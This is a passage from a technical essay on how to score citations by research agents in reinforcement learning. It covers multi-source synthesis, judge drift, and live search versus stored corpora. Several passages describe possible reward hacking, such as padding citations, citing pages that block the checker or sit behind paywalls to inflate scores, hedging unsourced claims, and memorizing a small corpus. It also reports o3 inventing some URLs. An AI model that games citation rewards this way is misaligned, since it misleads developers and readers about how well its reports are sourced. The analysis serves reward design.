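Joining the sources fixes recall, but ALCE's precision can still penalize careful citation. Suppose an agent writes, "The bridge opened in May 1954 after eight years of construction," and cites a local history website that gives both facts. It also cites the city's engineering records, which confirm the opening date but not the length of construction. Because the website supports the whole sentence without the records, ALCE marks the records as irrelevant and precision falls from 1 to 1/2. A careful writer might still cite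 the records, because they are probably more reliable on the date. With the rewards that Huang and colleagues used, adding the records would lower the sentence's total from 0.4 to 0.2.

ALCE's precision measure can penalize an agent for citing more evidence of a trend. Suppose an agent claims that traffic fell in more than one city after a tram opened, and each source covers one city. If it cites sources for two cities, both are necessary and precision is 1. If it adds a source for a third city where traffic also fell, no source supports the claim alone, but any two still support it without the third. ALCE then counts all three as irrelevant, and precision drops to 0. Huang and colleagues' rewards would fall from 0.6 to −0.4, although the evidence is stronger. Gao and colleagues also allow at most three citations per statement, so an agent couldn't cite all ten studies that show a trend.

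*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which scores automatically written research syntheses, is more lenient. It counts a citation as precise if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence. The engineering records would pass because they support the opening date, while a page about a different bridge would still fail. But the rule may not help with "The bridge opened nine years before the tunnel," because that sentence makes only one claim and neither page supports it alone. If the agent instead writes, "The bridge opened in 1954 and the tunnel in 1963, nine years later," each page supports one of the dates, so both citations pass.

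### Other reasons why sound synthesis fails

Splitting a report into claims can remove the context needed to understand them. "It carried twice as many people" can't be understood without the previous sentence, so a checker may reject it even when given the right sources. Splitting can also separate a claim from part of its evidence. If the software attaches only the nearest citation to each clause, a comparison at the end of a sentence loses the first of its two sources.

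Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph, and software has to infer which sentences it covers. If the software applies the citation to every sentence, as Onweller and colleagues' pipeline does, a sentence that also draws on an earlier source is tested against the wrong page.

Agents also commonly cite a source for each fact and then end with an uncited conclusion. If DR Tulu's judge classifies the conclusion as needing a citation, it scores 0, even though the preceding sentences cite all the evidence. If the judge exempts the conclusion, it scores 1, and the citation reward doesn't test whether it follows from the evidence. A wrong conclusion, such as "The tunnel is therefore older", could then score as well as the correct one. These scores follow from the formula published by Shao and colleagues, who don't report how often such cases occur.

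Joined texts can become too long for the checker. ALCE joins at most three passages of 100 words, but three web pages can easily exceed the input limit of an entailment classifier. A judge model can read more, though Thakur and colleagues suspected that it does so less accurately. Sources can also contradict each other. If one page dates the bridge to 1954 and another to 1955, the joined text supports the claim that sources disagree, but it is unclear how a yes-or-no checker should label the claim that the bridge opened in 1954. The annotators in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* could choose "Citations Contradict Each Other" in such cases.

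An agent that adds citations after writing also has the difficult task of finding sources that together support each sentence. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes this as a combinatorial search. Twenty pages can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The paper found especially low citation coverage in two systems, and most of the uncovered sentences had no citation at all. One system used a tool that scores sources individually, and the other gave at most one citation per sentence. The paper suggests that both may have been looking for a single source to support each sentence, and it favors choosing quotations before writing.

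### How often checkers fail sound synthesis

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often checkers wrongly reject claims that need several web sources. The closest measurement is in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), which covers written reasoning on logic problems. It examined 230 claims that didn't follow from the premises their writers had cited, and found that 191 of them (83%) did follow from the problem's full set of original premises.

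Most of these failures therefore came from incomplete or wrong citations for conclusions that the problem could support. The checker was still right to reject them, since a reader with only the cited premises couldn't have reached the conclusion. The figure is also weak evidence of the rate for research agents, because each logic problem provides a fixed set of premises, while an agent can draw a conclusion that nothing it read supports.

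The usual tests of agreement with people don't measure this problem either. On 100 statement-page pairs, Du and colleagues' judge agreed with 96% of people's "supported" verdicts and 92% of their "unsupported" verdicts. But a person who sees only the page about the tunnel should also say that it doesn't support the comparison with the bridge. The judge and the person would agree, and the measure would still reject a sound claim. Leung and colleagues' labels also cover one page at a time, so their judges' rates of false rejection describe only pages that support a claim on their own.

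Scoring by pairs may have affected some published comparisons of agents. In Du and colleagues' results, the two research agents with the highest scores for insight had the lowest citation accuracy:

| Agent | Insight | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.5 | 81.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 45.3 | 78.0% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 39.4 | 90.2% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 35.4 | 83.6% |

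Du and colleagues attribute Perplexity's lead over the first two to a better ability to recall what the retrieved text says. Alternatively, more insightful reports may combine more sources and lose points for it. With only four agents, the pattern could easily be chance, and the data can't separate the explanations. Onweller and colleagues found that support fell when agents made more tool calls. Combining sources may explain this too, because agents that read more may also write more sentences that no single page supports. Rechecking the failed claims against all their cited pages together would show how many failed for this reason.

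### Inference that only looks like synthesis

A more lenient check can let through unsupported inferences, because they often have the same form as synthesis. Suppose an agent writes that a bridge pushed up local house prices, citing one page that says the bridge opened in 1954 and another that says prices rose in 1955. Each page supports part of the sentence, but neither supports the causal claim. Calculations can also go wrong when all the figures are correct. If the bridge carried 12,000 vehicles a day in 2019 and a tunnel carried 9,000 in 2023, it doesn't follow that the bridge is a third busier, because traffic may have changed in between.

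Some judges reading the joined pages will probably miss such gaps. At TREC, GPT-4o sometimes mistook a shared theme between a claim and a page for partial support. Joining several pages makes that mistake more likely and also lets agents pad their citations.

Even so, rejecting all synthesis carries its own risk in training. Suppose an agent draws 100 conclusions from several sources, and 70 are sound. A pairwise check rejects all 100, so the policy gains nothing by reasoning carefully and learns only to avoid such conclusions. Now suppose a judge that reads the sources together accepts 90% of the sound conclusions and 40% of the unsound ones. It accepts 63 sound conclusions and 12 unsound ones, so 16% of those it accepts are unsound. That error rate is high, but the judge still accepts sound conclusions more often than unsound ones, so training can reward better reasoning. However, the policy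 may also learn to write more of the unsound conclusions that the judge accepts.

### Ways to score synthesis

The most promising remedy is to have the agent state its premises with their sources and then mark the conclusion as an inference. For example, the agent could write, "The bridge opened in 1954 [first page] and the tunnel in 1963 [second page], so the bridge is nine years older." A checker can test each date against one page, then test the conclusion against the two dates alone. A program could check the subtraction. Readers can also see which part of the sentence comes from the agent. Zhang and colleagues' CaRR similarly requires connected evidence, but it gets the list of facts from the question.

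If the two premises and the inference count as three separate claims, the false statement about house prices scores 2/3, because both of its premises are true. The agent could also add obvious premises to raise its score. Giving the whole group the score of its weakest part would prevent both problems. The inference also needs its own check, or an agent could write "this suggests" before any claim it couldn't source. Requiring explicit premises everywhere would make reports longer and harder to read, so a developer might reserve this format for calculations, causal claims and important conclusions.

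Partial credit is easier to add, but it can't distinguish a sound conclusion from an unsound one if the judge still sees one page at a time. Each page contains half of the evidence for the comparison between the bridge and the tunnel, so each might earn 0.5. Each page also contains half of the material in the claim about house prices, so each might earn 0.5 there too, and the sound and unsound conclusions would then get the same score. Partial credit makes more sense when the judge sees the pages together, because it can then reflect how much of a claim they jointly cover, as in DR Tulu's reward.

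*DeepScholar-Bench* uses a wider check, which counts a sentence as covered if every claim in it is supported by sources cited in that sentence or within a set number of sentences before or after it. It also treats the background supplied with the task as an implicit source. This handles citations at the end of a paragraph and uncited conclusions, and seems reasonable for evaluating finished reports. Used as a reward, it would let a sentence pass without adequate citations of its own if sources cited nearby supported it, so an agent could learn to cite less often. With a window of one sentence on each side and two sources per sentence, the checker or a reader looking for the evidence may have to read six sources.

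The logic problems suggest an addition that would take less work. When a claim fails against its cited sources, software could search everything the agent retrieved for the missing evidence and test the claim again. A claim that passes the second test needs another citation. It could earn some credit, but less than a properly cited claim, because the reader still can't check it from the sources provided. A claim that fails both tests may need to be removed. Only failed claims would be retested, so the extra work would decrease as the agent's citations improved.

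## Whether to score citations against the live web or stored copies

A checker needs a page's text to judge whether the page supports a claim. A developer can download the page again when scoring the answer, or keep the text that the agent read. If the developer downloads it again, the same answer can earn different rewards on different days. Suppose an agent writes that a bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day and cites the city's traffic page, and the city updates the figure to 13,000 overnight. A checker that downloads the page the next morning will reject the claim, although the page supported it when the agent wrote it. The city could also have deleted the page, or its server could refuse requests from programs.

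The live web also affects the reward before scoring begins, because the agent can only cite what its searches find.

### Unstable search results

Shao and colleagues sent the same 100 queries to Google twice, either almost at the same time or about a week apart. The table shows how many results the two lists shared on average, and how many of those were at the same rank.

| | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
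|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interval, shared | 0.88 | 2.53 | 4.20 | 7.67 |
| Short interval, same rank | 0.88 | 2.35 | 3.48 | 5.64 |
| One week, shared | 0.77 | 2.04 | 3.34 | 6.01 |
| One week, same rank | 0.77 | 1.71 | 2.22 | 2.93 |

Even with almost no delay, the first result differed for 12 of the 100 queries. After a week, four of the top ten results had typically changed, and only about three were still at the same rank.

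GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question, each based on its own searches, so differences in live search results add noise to the comparison. If the agent sends Google the same query for two answers and only one search returns the page with the best evidence, the answer based on that search may earn a higher support reward even though the agent searched and wrote no better. The noise should mostly cancel out over thousands of questions, but it makes each comparison less informative.

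Shao and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 short questions with the same search tools, and 29.3% of the final answers differed. Randomness in both the model and the search engine contributes to that figure. Scoring one set of answers twice changed the average by only 1.3 points, though individual verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

### Failed searches during training

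Several times during DR Tulu's training, Shao and colleagues ran out of credits with Serper, which supplied their Google results, and web searches returned errors until they refilled the account. The reward fell, the answers got shorter, and the agent made more tool calls because it retried the failed ones. The outage they describe in most detail began just after step 1,000. They still consider the training fairly robust to such errors, because the model did much better on their benchmarks at step 1,900 than at step 1,000. That outage is poor evidence about citation rewards, though, because they weren't using a citation reward at the time.

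A failure that lowers every reward in a GRPO group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, but a failure that affects only one answer distorts them. Suppose four answers should earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, but the checker can't load the pages cited in the best one and gives it 0.2. Its advantage falls from +1.4 to −1.5, so training discourages the answer it should have reinforced.

A complete search outage can also change which answers receive the highest reward. An agent without search results has no valid sources to cite, so DR Tulu's citation formula would give the highest score to the answer with the fewest claims that need a source. A long outage could then teach the policy to write vaguely. Discarding any group in which a search or download failed can prevent this, but it wastes some computation.

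### A judge that changed during a study

A checker that searches the web for itself is exposed to the same problems. Naboulsi's web-searching judge reviewed 31,980 citations that the databases hadn't confirmed. Partway through the work, the judge began to check less and to call more citations fabricated. Naboulsi divided the run into three parts according to how much checking the judge reported:

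| Part of the run | Citations | No checking reported | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of models, questions and prompts hardly changed between the parts, so the citations probably don't explain the shift. In the third part, the judge checked as much as it had at the start, but it still called about half of the citations fabricated. A developer who monitored only the amount of checking would have thought the problem had gone away.

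To test the judge directly, Naboulsi reran it on 250 citations from each of the first two parts, using the same prompts. In the sample from the first part, the number it labeled fabricated rose from 83 to 111, almost entirely because of 29 citations it had originally labeled unverifiable. Only 9 of the 500 citations switched between real and fabricated, so the judge had mainly become more likely to treat a failure to find a source as proof that the source didn't exist.

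Naboulsi used this exercise only to measure the drift, keeping the original verdicts and treating the fabrication rates from the degraded period as upper bounds. A larger re-judging, of 6,852 citations, changed the study's results, but it corrected the database lookup's errors rather than the drift. The judge couldn't verify 188 of those citations, and for at least 45 it reported that a website had refused access. The true number may be higher, because the judge didn't always report why it had failed.

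Naboulsi found no clear sign that the drift had distorted the study's main comparisons, partly because each part of the run contained a similar mix of material. A training run lacks that safeguard because the policy and the judge both change over time. If the judge becomes stricter halfway through, the reward curve will make the policy look as though it has got worse.

The cause of the drift is unknown. Storing the pages would rule out changes on the web, but not a change in the judge model, so a developer also needs a judge whose weights stay fixed. Rescoring the same few hundred stored claims and sources at regular intervals would reveal drift from either cause. Logging the time of each check would also help, because Naboulsi's records had no timestamps and the periods had to be worked out from the order of the verdicts.

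### Three ways to keep the evidence fixed

The simplest method is to store the text the agent read and give it to the checker, as DR Tulu's snippet store does. The agent still searches the live web, so it can find different pages from one answer to the next, but later edits and blocked downloads can't affect the verdict.

Caching tool calls means saving the result of each search or download and returning it whenever an agent makes the same request. DR Tulu's tool software has a shared cache, which Shao and colleagues describe as a way to work efficiently within providers' rate limits. A cache can also make comparisons within a group of answers fairer, because identical queries return the same results. Caching doesn't help when queries differ by a word, and it can preserve a temporary error unless the software is set not to save errors.

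The strictest option is to confine the agent to a fixed corpus. The developer collects a set of pages, builds a search index over them, and lets the agent search and read only those pages.

| | Same query gives the same results | Later edits affect the score | Agent can find new pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Store the text the agent read | No | No | Yes |
| Cache tool calls | After the first request | Not if the checker uses the cache | Yes |
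| Fixed corpus | Yes | No | No |

The text an agent reads can differ from the page it cites. During evaluation, DR Tulu's browser has Qwen3-8B summarize long web pages before the agent reads them. If the summary contains a mistake and the agent repeats it, a checker that reads the summary will accept the claim. In training, Shao and colleagues cut long pages short instead, which avoids invented facts but can remove a qualification further down. A developer should store both the original page and the version the agent saw, and check at least a sample of claims against the original.

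### A fixed corpus compared with live search

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a free search service over two fixed collections. One has about 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a 2022 crawl, chosen from the most visited part of the web. The other has over 180 million pages from FineWeb, collected in late 2024. An agent or a checker can also request the stored text for any address in the collections, so a citation still leads to the page as the crawler saved it.

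Ning and colleagues ran several research systems on 1,000 questions, first with their usual commercial search and then with ClueWeb22. Two of the systems that used both kinds of search cited sources regularly. In the table, "support" is the average grade for claims with citations, "cited" is the share of factual claims with at least one citation, and "coverage" is the share of expected points in the report.

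| System and search | Support | Cited | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, commercial | 89.1 | 94.3 | 60.6 |
| GPT-Researcher, ClueWeb22 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 64.7 |
| OpenDeepSearch, commercial | 85.9 | 97.8 | 32.9 |
| OpenDeepSearch, ClueWeb22 | 81.3 | 94.8 | 42.8 |

Both systems cited slightly worse with the fixed corpus, but their order stayed the same on every measure. Ning and colleagues conclude that their service can replace commercial search in research, though for citations this rests on only two systems. The higher coverage may also overstate the corpus's quality, because the expected points came from ClueWeb22 pages that search users had clicked on for these questions.

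Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. Citation scores had the lowest correlation of all the measures, and for most questions a high score with one search engine didn't predict a high score with the other. Ning and colleagues point out that different search results change the claims an agent makes as well as the support for them. Some of the disagreement would probably appear between two runs with the same search engine too, since a model rarely writes the same report twice. A fixed corpus that preserves average scores may still change the feedback a policy gets on a particular question.

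### Corpora built around the questions

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a much smaller corpus for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard search questions with short answers. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages that proved every part. People then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence. To make the search harder, Chen and colleagues added pages that Google returned for related queries but that didn't contain the evidence. The final set has 100,195 documents and 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

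On a fixed corpus, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and 70.1% with a neural search model. Because the corpus was the same, the difference came from the search software. A commercial search provider can make a similar change without telling anyone, and a developer who trains on live search might credit the improvement to the policy.

But the corpus contains evidence for every question, so an agent trained on it would never learn to report that no adequate source exists. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark that matches the questions to ClimbMix, a web collection of 553 million documents that wasn't built for them. This version is less artificial in this respect, but it keeps a question only if the collection contains evidence for every step of the reasoning, so the agent can still assume that an answer exists.

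Researchers seem to use these corpora mainly for testing. *CAFE* (2026), for instance, takes a seven-billion-parameter agent from other experiments and tests it on BrowseComp-Plus. The share of exactly correct answers was 4.4% before training, 5.3% after imitation and 6.8% after GRPO. No published agent seems to have been trained with a citation reward on BrowseComp-Plus or either DeepResearchGym collection, so nobody knows whether citation habits learned there carry over to the live web.

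### What stored copies cost

Stored pages go out of date. If a page from 2022 says a bridge is closed for repairs, an agent that repeats this in the present tense gets full marks for support, even if the bridge reopened years ago. The problem would be smaller if the agent were shown the date of each page and had to date claims that may have changed.

A fixed corpus also lacks most of the web, so a citation to a real article outside it may look invented. When building their corpus, Chen and colleagues dropped 137 of the 1,142 questions for which o3 had supplied evidence because at least one cited page failed to download. o3 had made up some of the addresses, and others belonged to real pages that their software couldn't retrieve.

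Leaving unreachable pages out of the score would create a loophole if the score were used as a training reward, though it seems fairer. One of Shao and colleagues' evaluation prompts does this when a page is empty or shows an error. An agent with eight supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 80%. If its citations for the two unsupported claims point to pages that block the checker, the software leaves those claims out and the score rises to 100%. The same prompt tells the judge to count a claim as supported when only the page's title is available and it looks relevant, which would reward citing paywalled articles. Storing what the agent read closes the loophole, as long as a citation to anything outside the store earns nothing.

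A policy trained for long enough on a small corpus may memorize it. The 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus have at most about 5,000 evidence documents, or about 5% of the collection. A policy that saw these questions repeatedly could learn which documents matter, or which wording works best with its particular search model, and score higher without getting better at research. A developer could detect this by testing the policy on another corpus with different search software. Larger collections are harder to memorize but cost more to run. DeepResearchGym represents each page by 1,024 numbers, so at four bytes per number the index for its 87 million pages takes up about 360 gigabytes, compared with roughly 3 gigabytes for all the text in BrowseComp-Plus.

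Copyright limits what a developer can share. Researchers have to sign a research-only license before using ClueWeb22, though FineWeb doesn't require one. Storing only the snippets an agent read makes the collection smaller, but publishing it so that others can repeat the scoring still means distributing other people's text.

### Choosing a design for training and for testing

Live search combined with stored text and a shared cache is probably the best design for a training reward. The agent learns to work with the web its users will search, and the reward depends on the text the agent read. The checker also doesn't have to download each page again, which saves time and removes a source of error.

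A fixed corpus suits experiments that compare rewards. When Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with and without its citation reward, for example, the two models could have received different search results or encountered different outages. Repeating the comparison on a fixed corpus would rule out those differences, though it would still take several runs of each model to allow for chance.

A test of deployed behavior has to use the live web, because users encounter stale results, blocked pages and dead links. It should run on several dates and exclude pages that give away the answers. When Shao and colleagues tested agents on questions about genetic variants, they blocked search results that led to the paper they had taken the answers from. They couldn't do this for commercial systems, but none of those systems cited the paper.

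The developer should also save each cited page during the test and score the citations twice, once against the saved text and again against the live page some weeks later. Suppose the saved text supports 90% of the claims, but the live pages support only 80% a month later. Then one claim in ten went beyond what the agent had read. The further drop of ten points comes from pages that have changed or become inaccessible, which training the agent wouldn't prevent. Linking to an archived copy alongside the live page would let readers check those claims too.
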